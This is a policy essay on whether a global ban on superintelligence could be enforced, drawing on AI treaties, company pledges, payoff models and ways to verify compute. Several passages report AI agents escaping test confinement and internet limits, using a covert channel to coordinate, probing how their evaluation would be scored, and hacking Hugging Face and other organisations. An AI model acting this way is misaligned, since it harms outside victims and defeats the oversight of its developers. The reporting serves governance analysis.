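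The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons shows how little a ban may achieve when only a few countries have the weapon. In 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt it, and it came into force in 2021. None of the nine nuclear powers has joined, and none has given up a warhead because of it. A superintelligence treaty without the United States and China would resemble the nuclear ban more than the mine ban, because most of its members would be giving up something they could not do anyway.

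## What has been agreed about advanced AI, and whether it has been kept

No group of countries has agreed to ban superintelligence. But governments and companies have accepted many lesser obligations about advanced AI, and how well they have kept them gives some idea of how they would treat a stricter rule. A few of these obligations are laws, and a regulator can fine a company that breaks them, but most are promises with no penalty for breaking them.

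| Rule or promise | Who accepted it or must obey it | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Companies that offer such models in the EU | Fines, or an order to withdraw the model |
| California's frontier AI law | The largest developers | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | States that ratify it | Discussion among the members |
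| UNESCO recommendation (2021) | 193 states | No penalty |
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | 28 countries and the EU | No penalty |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | 16 companies, later 20 | No penalty |
| US–China statement on nuclear weapons (2024) | The two presidents | No penalty |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Six companies | No penalty |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders by late November | No penalty |

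### Laws that bind some developers

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose AI on companies that develop the largest models. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, puts the threshold at 10²⁵ training operations, ten times the ceiling in the draft treaties by Miotti and by Scher and colleagues. A company may exceed this threshold, but it must then notify the European Commission, test the model for serious dangers, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

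A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the fine could reach $600 million. The Commission can also order a model off the European market, which might cost the company more. It gained the power to fine these developers only in August 2026, so there is hardly any record to judge.

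The Act also binds American and Chinese companies if they offer their models in Europe. It does not cover military or national security uses, and it largely exempts research until a company puts a model on the market. A company that used a dangerous model only to help its own engineers could probably avoid much of the Act.

California and New York set their threshold higher, at 10²⁶ operations. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. A company's voluntary promise becomes enforceable once it is in the plan, but the company may change the plan at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons.

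The only binding treaty on AI in general comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The Council adopted it in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September, and Canada and Japan signed in February 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada signs the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). States that ratify the treaty promise to respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI, but have a good deal of choice in how they deal with private companies.

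The treaty's exemptions cover most of what concerns people who fear superintelligence. It excludes national defence, lets members exempt national security, and mostly leaves out research on systems not yet in use. It would not cover a dangerous training run in a military laboratory. Members report to one another on what they have done, but no court can punish them. Homeland Security News Wire's *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* argues that existing AI frameworks, including this treaty, have too narrow a scope, too few members, no enforcement, or some combination of these.

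Governments can act much faster against a company on their own soil. In June 2026 the United States imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and required the company to restrict access by foreign nationals. Anthropic suspended access to both. Business Standard's *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns* reports that more than a hundred trusted American companies and institutions regained access less than two weeks later, after Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards and agreed to work more closely with the authorities. The government acted for its own security, but a state that can cut off access to a model within days could also enforce a ban at home if it wanted one.

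### Promises from Bletchley to Seoul

International promises about frontier AI began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU declared that such systems could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The Logic's *Countries pledge more AI governance cooperation, new scientific network* reports that they also agreed to set up a scientific network to monitor progress in AI. Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, acknowledged that nobody agreed on whether, how or when the risks would materialise. The governments promised to cooperate but did not give anything up, so it is hard to say what would count as a breach.

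The companies promised more in Seoul in May 2024, when sixteen developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese firm Zhipu, agreed to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. Each framework would state the point at which a model's risks became intolerable. If a company could not keep the risks below that point, it would not develop or release the model. This is the closest thing to a red line that the leading developers have jointly accepted, although each company sets its own threshold.

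Governments then lost interest in safety for a while. Olson, in *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe*, complained that the statement from the February 2025 summit in Paris dealt more with economic opportunity than with the testing that companies had promised at Bletchley and Seoul. About 60 countries signed the statement. The United States and Britain refused, for nearly opposite reasons; Britain thought the text offered too little practical clarity about global governance. Chesterman notes that many attendees thought the summit was more of a trade show than a forum on managing AI.

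### Two red lines that already exist

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cites two prohibitions that governments have already accepted. In one, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was useful for two rivals to say this publicly, but the agreement required very little of them, and they set up no means of checking each other's command systems. The last draft at the 2026 Non-Proliferation Treaty conference dropped human control despite their joint endorsement.

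The other prohibition, which is older and wider, dates from 2021, when all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation against using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. China was one of them, but its police have continued to use facial recognition and software that flags "suspicious" people to watch the Uyghurs of Xinjiang. No government could punish violations, so the case suggests that condemnation without enforcement works poorly. But the recommendation was also a weak form of condemnation, since few people have heard of it and hardly any officials can have felt ashamed of breaking it.

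### The White House accord and the Paris Call

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed what the White House called an accord on super intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026), but nobody can enforce it in court. The Brussels Times describes it as mainly self-regulation. An auditor could still be useful, particularly if its reports were public, but somebody would need the power to act on a bad report.

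Six weeks later, on 9 November, Emmanuel Macron brought together about fifty politicians, executives and researchers, some by video. They produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, also known as the Paris Declaration. The first signatories were the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, ten companies and four non-profits, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* also names Japan as an early supporter, but Japan's prime minister may have attended without signing. By 23 November Macron counted 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders.

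The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) opens by calling for advanced AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all". ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) has the fullest account of what each side promised.

- Developers will tell the public what their systems can do and what risks they know of. They will let qualified independent experts test the systems, strengthen internal oversight, and make sure they can shut a system down.
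- Governments will clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders, and will give whistleblowers a confidential way to report dangers.
- Everyone will work towards a common way of evaluating models, covering cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They will publish the results that are not sensitive in a shared public repository, and warn one another early about serious incidents.

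These are sensible measures. If companies published their test results in a standard form, outsiders could compare models, which is hard at present. But the signatories did not promise to refrain from building anything. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's announcement included no timetable or sanctions. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* adds that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed, although the US Treasury secretary was at the meeting.

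Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the contents of the Paris Call but that they would never work without regulators to follow them up. His complaint is fair, and the Call also looks like what Downs, Rocke and Barsoom term a shallow agreement, one that asks its parties to do little they would not have done anyway. Aguirre (2026) reports in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face had asked the Security Council in September for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. All three companies then signed the Call, which promised roughly this.

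Macron has since suggested a penalty for companies that reject the Paris principles. In a message to a UN summit in Barbados, he argued that companies should have to accept the principles before entering a market, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. That would be outcasting, and the EU could do it without American or Chinese consent. Google and Meta would have to sign or give up their European customers. But companies' home governments might retaliate with tariffs, and Washington has already shown that it dislikes foreign rules for its AI companies.

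### What governments are still discussing

The most important talks are between the United States and China, the two countries that have signed the least. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that, after Trump met Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the subject, with the next exchange due by November. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* also mentions plans for an AI hotline between them. Neither government has publicly accepted a limit on what it may build.

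A hotline can make an accident less likely to turn into a war, though it does not stop anyone from building a weapon. Washington and Moscow agreed on theirs in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests that August. The crisis had frightened both governments and made them readier to agree. The hotline did not produce the treaty, since negotiators had been working on a test ban for years. The AI incidents of 2026 may have begun to have a similar effect to the crisis, though Trump was still rejecting global regulation in November.

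At the Barbados summit on 23 November, UN secretary-general António Guterres called for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks. Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* quotes him asking governments to develop it within the next year and to back it with independent, credible oversight. He also made the request more modestly, as a call to "begin discussions". According to UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*, the framework would include shared safety measures, coordinated testing, basic transparency and independent evaluation of frontier models. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that he wanted national approaches to work together without forcing every country into one model.

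His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. It would help countries build their own safety institutions, since many have almost none. Gill said rich countries have about 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six.

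Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted something firmer. She thought an AI company should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and that a government should be able to switch off a model it had bought. She proposed making this off switch a condition of purchase. A small country could do that without a treaty if it found a company willing to sell on those terms. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence that Washington or Beijing had committed to anything at the summit. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push the issue.

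### The red lines deadline

Governments will almost certainly miss the end-of-2026 deadline set by the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. With five weeks left, Guterres was asking them to start work on something that would not be a treaty, and diplomats had just extended the talks on autonomous weapons to 2028.

The Finnish call for human control of frontier AI is the closest thing to the resolution or joint statement that the organisers would have accepted as a first step. Head Topics reports that 32 states and the European Commission have now signed it, up from 22 political leaders at its launch in September. That is quick progress, and about half the number of countries at which Finnemore and Sikkink would expect a norm to start spreading by itself. But the call does not specify any capability to forbid, as a red line must.

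### How companies score against their pledges

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to measure how far 16 companies had kept eight pledges made to the Biden administration from 2023 onwards. The pledges included letting outsiders test their systems, preventing theft of the numbers that make up a model, and helping people recognise AI-generated content. The researchers broke each pledge into specific actions and gave companies points for those that public sources confirmed.

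OpenAI did best, with 83 per cent, while the average was only a little over half. The companies did worst on their pledge to protect their models from theft, averaging 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The study measures only what companies disclose about their compliance, so a company with excellent security that kept quiet about it would also score zero. Most outsiders have no other evidence to go on.

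Stelling and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined the safety frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul. Of the 20 companies that had signed the commitments by then, twelve had published one. The researchers graded each framework on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 52 per cent.

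Those grades are partly subjective, since an aviation engineer's idea of good risk management may not suit software. But most companies had not said clearly which capabilities would make them stop development, and that gap is harder to excuse because the main thing they had agreed to do in Seoul was to state when the risks became intolerable.

Companies can fall short of their commitments without openly refusing to comply. Elon Musk's xAI had only a draft framework ready by the Seoul deadline, missed its own date for finishing it and published the final version months later. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and took about three weeks to publish its first safety document on the model. Sixty British politicians accused it of breaking its Seoul promises. Google said it had kept them, and it had called the March release experimental, so it was arguable whether the model had been released.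 The dispute was about what the words required, which is the kind of problem Chayes and Chayes describe. A regulator could have settled it, but the Seoul commitments did not provide for one.

### A pledge withdrawn and work paused

In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. It was the best-known pledge of its kind, and other companies wrote similar policies afterwards. In February 2026 Anthropic removed the pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the new policy meant the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

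Strictly speaking, Anthropic did not break its promise. It changed the rule openly, much as Finland left the mine ban, and as far as outsiders know it did so before the rule had ever required it to stop. The change is hard to reconcile with what the company signed in Seoul, but a breach would be difficult to prove because each company sets its own thresholds. California's law would not have prevented the change. Anthropic's reasoning also supports a binding rule, because a company that would stop if its rivals did needs some way to make them stop.

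OpenAI stopped work several times in 2026. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that the company announced in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It delayed its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in another training run got around limits on its internet access. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that OpenAI ended that run and within days said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI promised to resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

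OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its permissions, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

These decisions count against the claim that no developer will ever stop while its rivals carry on. OpenAI gave up weeks of training and a product launch, and nobody is known to have forced it to. The decisions are weaker evidence that companies would obey a ban. OpenAI acted after things had gone wrong, and it chose when each pause began and could choose when it ended. Outsiders could do little to check that the work had stopped. OpenAI also had business reasons to pause, since customers may not want a model that exceeds its instructions, and a company can expect lawsuits if its model does damage.

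A company's promises were a poor guide to what it did. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer, six months after withdrawing its pledge. Both companies seem to have responded more to visible danger in their own systems than to anything they had signed, which is reassuring about dangers that show up in time.

### A rule that OpenAI could not make its agents keep

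Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could hack and had meant to confine them to the test. In August, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test would be scored.

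Breaking into another company's computers is a crime almost everywhere, and OpenAI did not dispute that rule. It had signed the Seoul commitments and scored higher than any other company in Wang and colleagues' study. Anthropic had a similar problem and disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

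Most treaty theory assumes that whoever breaks a rule has chosen to. The Soviet Union decided to make germ weapons, and a large enough penalty might have deterred it. OpenAI had nothing to gain from the attack on Hugging Face and a good deal to lose. Heavier penalties would have given it more reason to be careful, which might have prevented this intrusion, but no penalty can make a company control a system that it does not know how to control.

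Criminal law is also poorly suited to such cases. A prosecutor would normally have to show that a person intended the hacking, but nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended it, and the agents cannot go to prison. Civil courts could still make OpenAI pay for the damage without proof of intent, which is roughly what Mottley wanted for her imaginary bank.

A scientific panel backed by the UN warned in September that current safeguards were "unravelling", and mentioned the attack on Hugging Face. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, responded by calling for licences that would require a company to guarantee, before developing a system and again before releasing it, that it could control the system. OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test, so a licence needed only for release would have come too late.

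The order in which people found out is also a problem for the Paris Call, whose early warnings depend heavily on developers reporting what goes wrong. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack had ended. Before then, OpenAI could honestly have told governments that it had nothing to report.

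## What a breach would gain, who would see it, and how many are tolerable

A government that secretly trained a forbidden system would do so on purpose, because it expected to gain more than it lost, whereas OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face against the company's wishes. Whether a ban could survive such governments depends on how many would expect to gain from a breach, whether anyone would notice in time, and how much harm one breach would do.

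### When building would pay

In this example, only two rival governments can build a superintelligence, and the payoffs are illustrative. If both hold back, each gets 5. A government that builds first and keeps control gets 10. If a superintelligence escapes control, everyone gets −100, whoever built it.

Let *p* be the chance of that catastrophe. A government that builds while its rival holds back can expect a payoff of 10 × (1 − *p*) − 100 × *p* = 10 − 110*p*. This is better than 5 only if *p* is below about 4.5 per cent. A government that puts the risk at 2 per cent would build, since it expects 7.8, and one that puts it at 10 per cent would not, since it expects −1. If building first were worth 20 instead of 10, governments would build at any risk below 12.5 per cent.

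If a rival builds anyway, holding back no longer keeps anyone safe. Suppose a government gets 0 if its rival wins the race and keeps control, and has an even chance of winning if it joins. Restraint then makes sense only if a second project makes catastrophe more likely, for instance because both sides skip safety work. If the rival's project alone carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, a government should stay out only if joining would push the risk above about 14 per cent.

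The table gives one government's payoffs at two levels of risk, assuming that a second project adds two percentage points.

| What the governments do | Payoff if one project carries a 2 per cent risk | Payoff if one project carries a 10 per cent risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 5 | 5 |
| It builds, its rival holds back | 7.8 | −1 |
| It holds back, its rival builds | −2 | −10 |
| Both build | 0.8 | −7.6 |

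At 2 per cent, building is better whatever the rival does, so both build and get 0.8 when they could have had 5. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't help, because each side would still do better by breaking them. At 10 per cent, each government prefers to hold back as long as the other does, and builds only if it expects the other to, so the governments mainly need to reassure each other. This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare.

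Scholars disagree about which game the United States and China are playing. Three RAND researchers called their 2025 report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), argued that the two countries face a "trust dilemma", much like a stag hunt. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), a talk on the draft treaty, Scher supports the second view by arguing that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage over opponents, whereas a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill its owner too.

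Both sides of this dispute could be right about different governments, because the game in the table depends on how risky a government believes building to be. The true risk determines what happens after somebody builds, but it affects the decision to build only by influencing what leaders believe. If the true risk were 20 per cent and a government thought it was 2 per cent, that government would still be in a prisoner's dilemma.

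A government's beliefs about the risk also determine how much reassurance it needs. In the example, a government that puts the risk at 10 per cent should hold back if it sees at least a 29 per cent chance that its rival will do the same. At 5 per cent, it would need an 84 per cent chance. Inspectors would therefore matter most to governments that were moderately worried about superintelligence. Those that were very worried would need less proof, and those that were hardly worried would want to build even if they knew their rivals had stopped.

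The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), describes how fear of a rival can outweigh a known danger. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Further calculations indicated that it would not. Bostrom supposes that the calculations had instead left a 1 per cent chance, and that ten more years of study could have settled the question. The project's leaders would have wanted everyone to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would not wait.

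Calculations can be wrong, too. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not add to the explosion. Nobody can calculate the risk from superintelligence even that well.

A government that expected its rival to dominate it might value losing the race at −50 rather than 0. If the rival's project carried a 10 per cent risk, this government would join the race unless joining pushed the risk above about 44 per cent. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that officials might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" if they thought the alternative was falling behind.

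With more than two governments, the most optimistic one decides. Rendall and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose the true risk is well above 4.5 per cent, but each of ten governments has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly estimating that it is below that figure. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one of them will think it worth building alone. Sharing evidence would help, since governments that had seen the same tests would be less likely to reach very different estimates.

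A breach might also be profitable long before anybody built a superintelligence, because a company can sell each improvement in AI, whereas nuclear weapons cost money to keep. Scher compares the market for ozone-damaging chemicals at the time of the Montreal Protocol, around $10 billion, with Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion in August 2025. These figures measure different things, and he guesses that the AI industry is really about thirty times larger than the chemicals market was. Either way, governments would be giving up far more than they did to protect the ozone layer.

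### What outsiders could see

Rivals in a stag hunt will hold back if they can see each other doing so. In a prisoner's dilemma, nobody can punish a breach that goes unnoticed. Frontier AI currently needs a lot of equipment, which makes breaches easier to detect. Scher says that one H100 chip uses about as much power as an average home, so a data centre with 50,000 of them draws as much as a fair-sized town. Companies usually announce where they are building them. A secret data centre would need a power supply, cooling and construction workers, all of which satellites or spies could notice.

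New chips are also fairly easy to track. Scher thinks about three factories in the world make the main processors in these chips, though he calls this speculative. Inspectors at those factories could count every processor that left.

Chips that companies have already bought are harder to find. Governments could require owners to report them, and Scher expects most companies to obey. He is less sure how the United States and China could each confirm that the other had enforced its reporting law. Scher and colleagues would combine sales records, electricity data, inspections and whistleblowers. Whistleblowers can reveal things that no satellite would show, but nobody can count on them to come forward. Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people and stayed hidden for about fifteen years.

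Finding a chip does not show what it is being used for, because the same chips can run a chatbot or train its successor. Researchers have suggested several ways to tell these uses apart.

- The chip itself could report what kind of work it is doing. This would be very informative, but the owner might be a government with the skill to tamper with the chip.
- Inspectors could limit the connections between groups of chips. In a large training run, each group processes different data and must constantly share what it has learned with the others. Groups that only answer users' questions hardly need to communicate.
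- The owner could record its work, and inspectors could repeat a small, randomly chosen part of it on their own machines. If the results matched, the rest of the record would probably be honest too.

Scher says this research is at an early stage. Limits on connections would also become less useful if developers learned to train models over slow links, which some are trying to do.

Even now, a breach would not require a data centre the size of a town. The table shows roughly how many H100 chips a cheat would need to finish a training run in ten weeks, assuming that every sixteen chips perform 10²² operations a week.

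| Size of training run | H100 chips needed |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations, the ceiling in the 2025 draft treaty | 160 |
| 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold | 1,600 |
| 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold | 16,000 |

The ceiling in the draft treaty is low enough that inspectors might miss a project that slightly exceeded it. A project with 160 chips would use as much power as 160 homes and could fit in an ordinary office building, though one with 16,000 would be much harder to hide. Companies have already trained many models above the ceiling without catastrophe, so missing a small breach is less of a concern than it seems. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling low partly to leave a margin for such mistakes.

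Better algorithms will shrink that margin. Anson Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. Scher and colleagues cite a similar rate, a fall of two-thirds a year. If the requirement kept halving every eight months, a project that needs 16,000 chips today would need about 90 in five years. If each halving took fourteen months, it would need about 800, still few enough to hide.

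These estimates may overstate what small secret projects could achieve. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the improvement in algorithms came from a design change whose advantage grows with the amount of computing, and that progress had been much slower for small models. Researchers also made these gains while publishing freely and running many experiments, and a ban would restrict both.

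Scher considers the ban on research one of the weakest parts of his plan, because it is so hard to verify. A better training method can begin as an idea in somebody's notebook. Inspectors might interview researchers or notice when well-known ones stopped publishing, as physicists did during the Second World War, but they could not search everyone's notes.

A cheat could steal a model instead of training one. Even a large model can fit on a few portable drives. Copying leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft, whereas stolen plutonium leaves a gap in the stock. The thief would still need chips to run the model, but far fewer than its developer used to train it. A treaty that let companies keep their most capable existing models would therefore have to require guarding those models as well as counting chips. But the risk of theft also makes training a forbidden model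 less attractive. Rendall and colleagues cite writers who think espionage would make any lead in AI short-lived.

### Why states refuse inspectors

Governments often refuse the extra inspection that seems the obvious answer to most of these gaps, and *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why. It starts from the puzzle that two rivals that both arm may end up no safer and much poorer, so both should prefer an agreement that saves the money. A government that means to keep an agreement can prove it by letting the other side inspect, so the usual explanation, that each side fears the other would cheat, does not resolve the puzzle.

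In one model of arms control, a state might arm in secret and another tries to find out. The second state needs enough access to catch cheating before it succeeds. But an inspector looking for forbidden missiles also learns where a base is weakly defended. If the inspecting state learns enough, it would rather attack, or exploit the knowledge in an arms race, than keep the agreement. A deal is possible only if inspectors can detect cheating with less access than would make the inspected state unsafe.

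If inspectors could learn about cheating and nothing else, a deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting cheating was. With good enough monitoring, the inspecting state would discover a breach at once and could respond as it would have without an agreement. Neither side would be militarily worse off for signing, and both would save the cost of arming.

Coe and Vaynman find the same problem in three arms races that together account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections, because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Other governments took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed how weak its forces were, while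 France insisted on them to watch Germany. The great powers did limit battleships, which spies could count without anyone's permission. Most Cold War agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor for itself.

Their theory suggests that limits on huge data centres would be easier to agree on than limits on research. Satellites can see the buildings, but checking research would mean talking to a rival's best scientists and reading their work. The theory also suggests that inspections are easier to accept where civilian companies own the sites and few other secrets are nearby. That describes American data centres better than Chinese ones, but it fits the American ones only partly, because the companies that run them also work for the armed forces, hold millions of customers' private data, and keep the models a rival would like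 to steal at those sites.

A complete ban needs closer monitoring than a limit does. Coe and Vaynman observe that a state allowed a hundred nuclear weapons gains much less from one secret bomb than a state allowed none. A ban on superintelligence resembles a ban on all nuclear weapons, because the first superintelligence would change the balance of power more than any that followed.

AI is also hard to restrict because it is useful for almost everything. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that agreements to restrict a technology's military uses while preserving its civilian ones are hardest to reach when outsiders can't easily tell the two apart and the technology is used throughout the economy and the armed forces. Both conditions seem to hold for AI.

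Some of the methods Scher describes could reduce the problem because they reveal little except cheating. An inspector could check that a cable carries only a small amount of data without reading any of it. A chip could report that it was training a model without revealing the training method. If such techniques worked, governments could accept much closer monitoring at the same risk to their secrets. Research on them may therefore do more for a treaty than tougher penalties would.

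Even clear evidence of cheating may not lead to action. A government that reveals how it caught a cheat may lose the spy who told it, or teach others how to avoid detection. NIPP (2026), from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research group sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually "loath to call out and seriously act upon" breaches because it wants to protect the negotiations. Democracies do sometimes overlook cheating for this reason. They would probably be less willing to do so if they thought a breach could kill their own citizens, but an official who had spent years negotiating a treaty would still be tempted to believe an innocent explanation.

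Governments' attitudes to inspection can change. Political uncertainty at home, such as a change of leader or social unrest, can make agreements between enemies possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026), a summary of Vaynman's latest book. Gorbachev's rise was part of the reason the Soviet Union accepted American inspectors in 1987. Campaigners and diplomats can't arrange such an opportunity, but they can have a draft agreement ready for one.

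### How many breaches a ban could survive

Suppose ten governments or companies can build a superintelligence, and each has a 1 per cent chance of breaking the ban in any year. Over ten years, they have a hundred chances to break it between them, so we should expect one breach on average. If their decisions are independent, the chance that nobody breaks the ban in that time is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. A breach is therefore more likely than not, even though each of them is 99 per cent likely to comply in any given year.

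| Capable actors | Yearly chance that each one cheats | Chance of no breach in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 per cent | 82 per cent |
| 10 | 1 per cent | 37 per cent |
| 50 | 1 per cent | less than 1 per cent |
| 10 | 0.1 per cent | 90 per cent |

The prohibition on murder survives some 400,000 breaches a year because each does limited harm. The total is high mainly because eight billion people are in a position to commit murder, and only about one in 20,000 does so each year. If ten actors were able to build superintelligence and each broke a ban on it at that rate, the chance of ten years without a breach would be 99.5 per cent.

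The number of capable actors could therefore matter more than how strongly each feels about the rule. If better algorithms eventually allowed 10,000 groups to build a superintelligence, and each was as unlikely to break the rule as the average person is to commit murder, the chance of going ten years without a breach would again be below 1 per cent.

This is a version of the argument in Bostrom's paper, which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered in the 1930s how to make a nuclear bomb from a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Szilard could not have kept this secret for long. Even if the idea of destroying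 a city had horrified nearly everybody, a few people would have done it out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what happened.

Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, governments cannot reliably stop small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns, no reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake, and people's motives vary widely. By devastation he means something at least as bad as 15 per cent of humanity dying or world output falling by more than half for over a decade.

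Bostrom also describes black balls that could cause disaster without a madman, because they give powerful and fairly normal actors a reason to do something disastrous. One example is a weapon that guarantees victory to whoever strikes first. On Yudkowsky's view of the danger, superintelligence would belong in this group for now, since only a few rich companies and states could build it and they have strong reasons to try. As the cost of building it fell, it would become more like the example of the battery and the sheets of glass.

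If the hypothesis is right, condemnation is not enough. Even if more than 99 per cent of people regarded an act as unthinkable, the rest would still be enough to cause catastrophe. Bostrom thinks that surviving black balls in general would require much stronger policing and global governance than any country or institution has today. He says that mass surveillance would be necessary if, for example, a single malicious person could start a pandemic that killed billions. Critics often take him to be recommending worldwide surveillance, but his claim is conditional, as a commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out. Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

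His argument is persuasive about weapons that anyone could make at home, but it applies less well to a ban on superintelligence, at least while training one takes thousands of chips. Governments would have to watch a few hundred large buildings and some factories, not everybody. They would have to watch more as the equipment got cheaper, which is a reason to worry about how long a ban can last, but not to reject one now.

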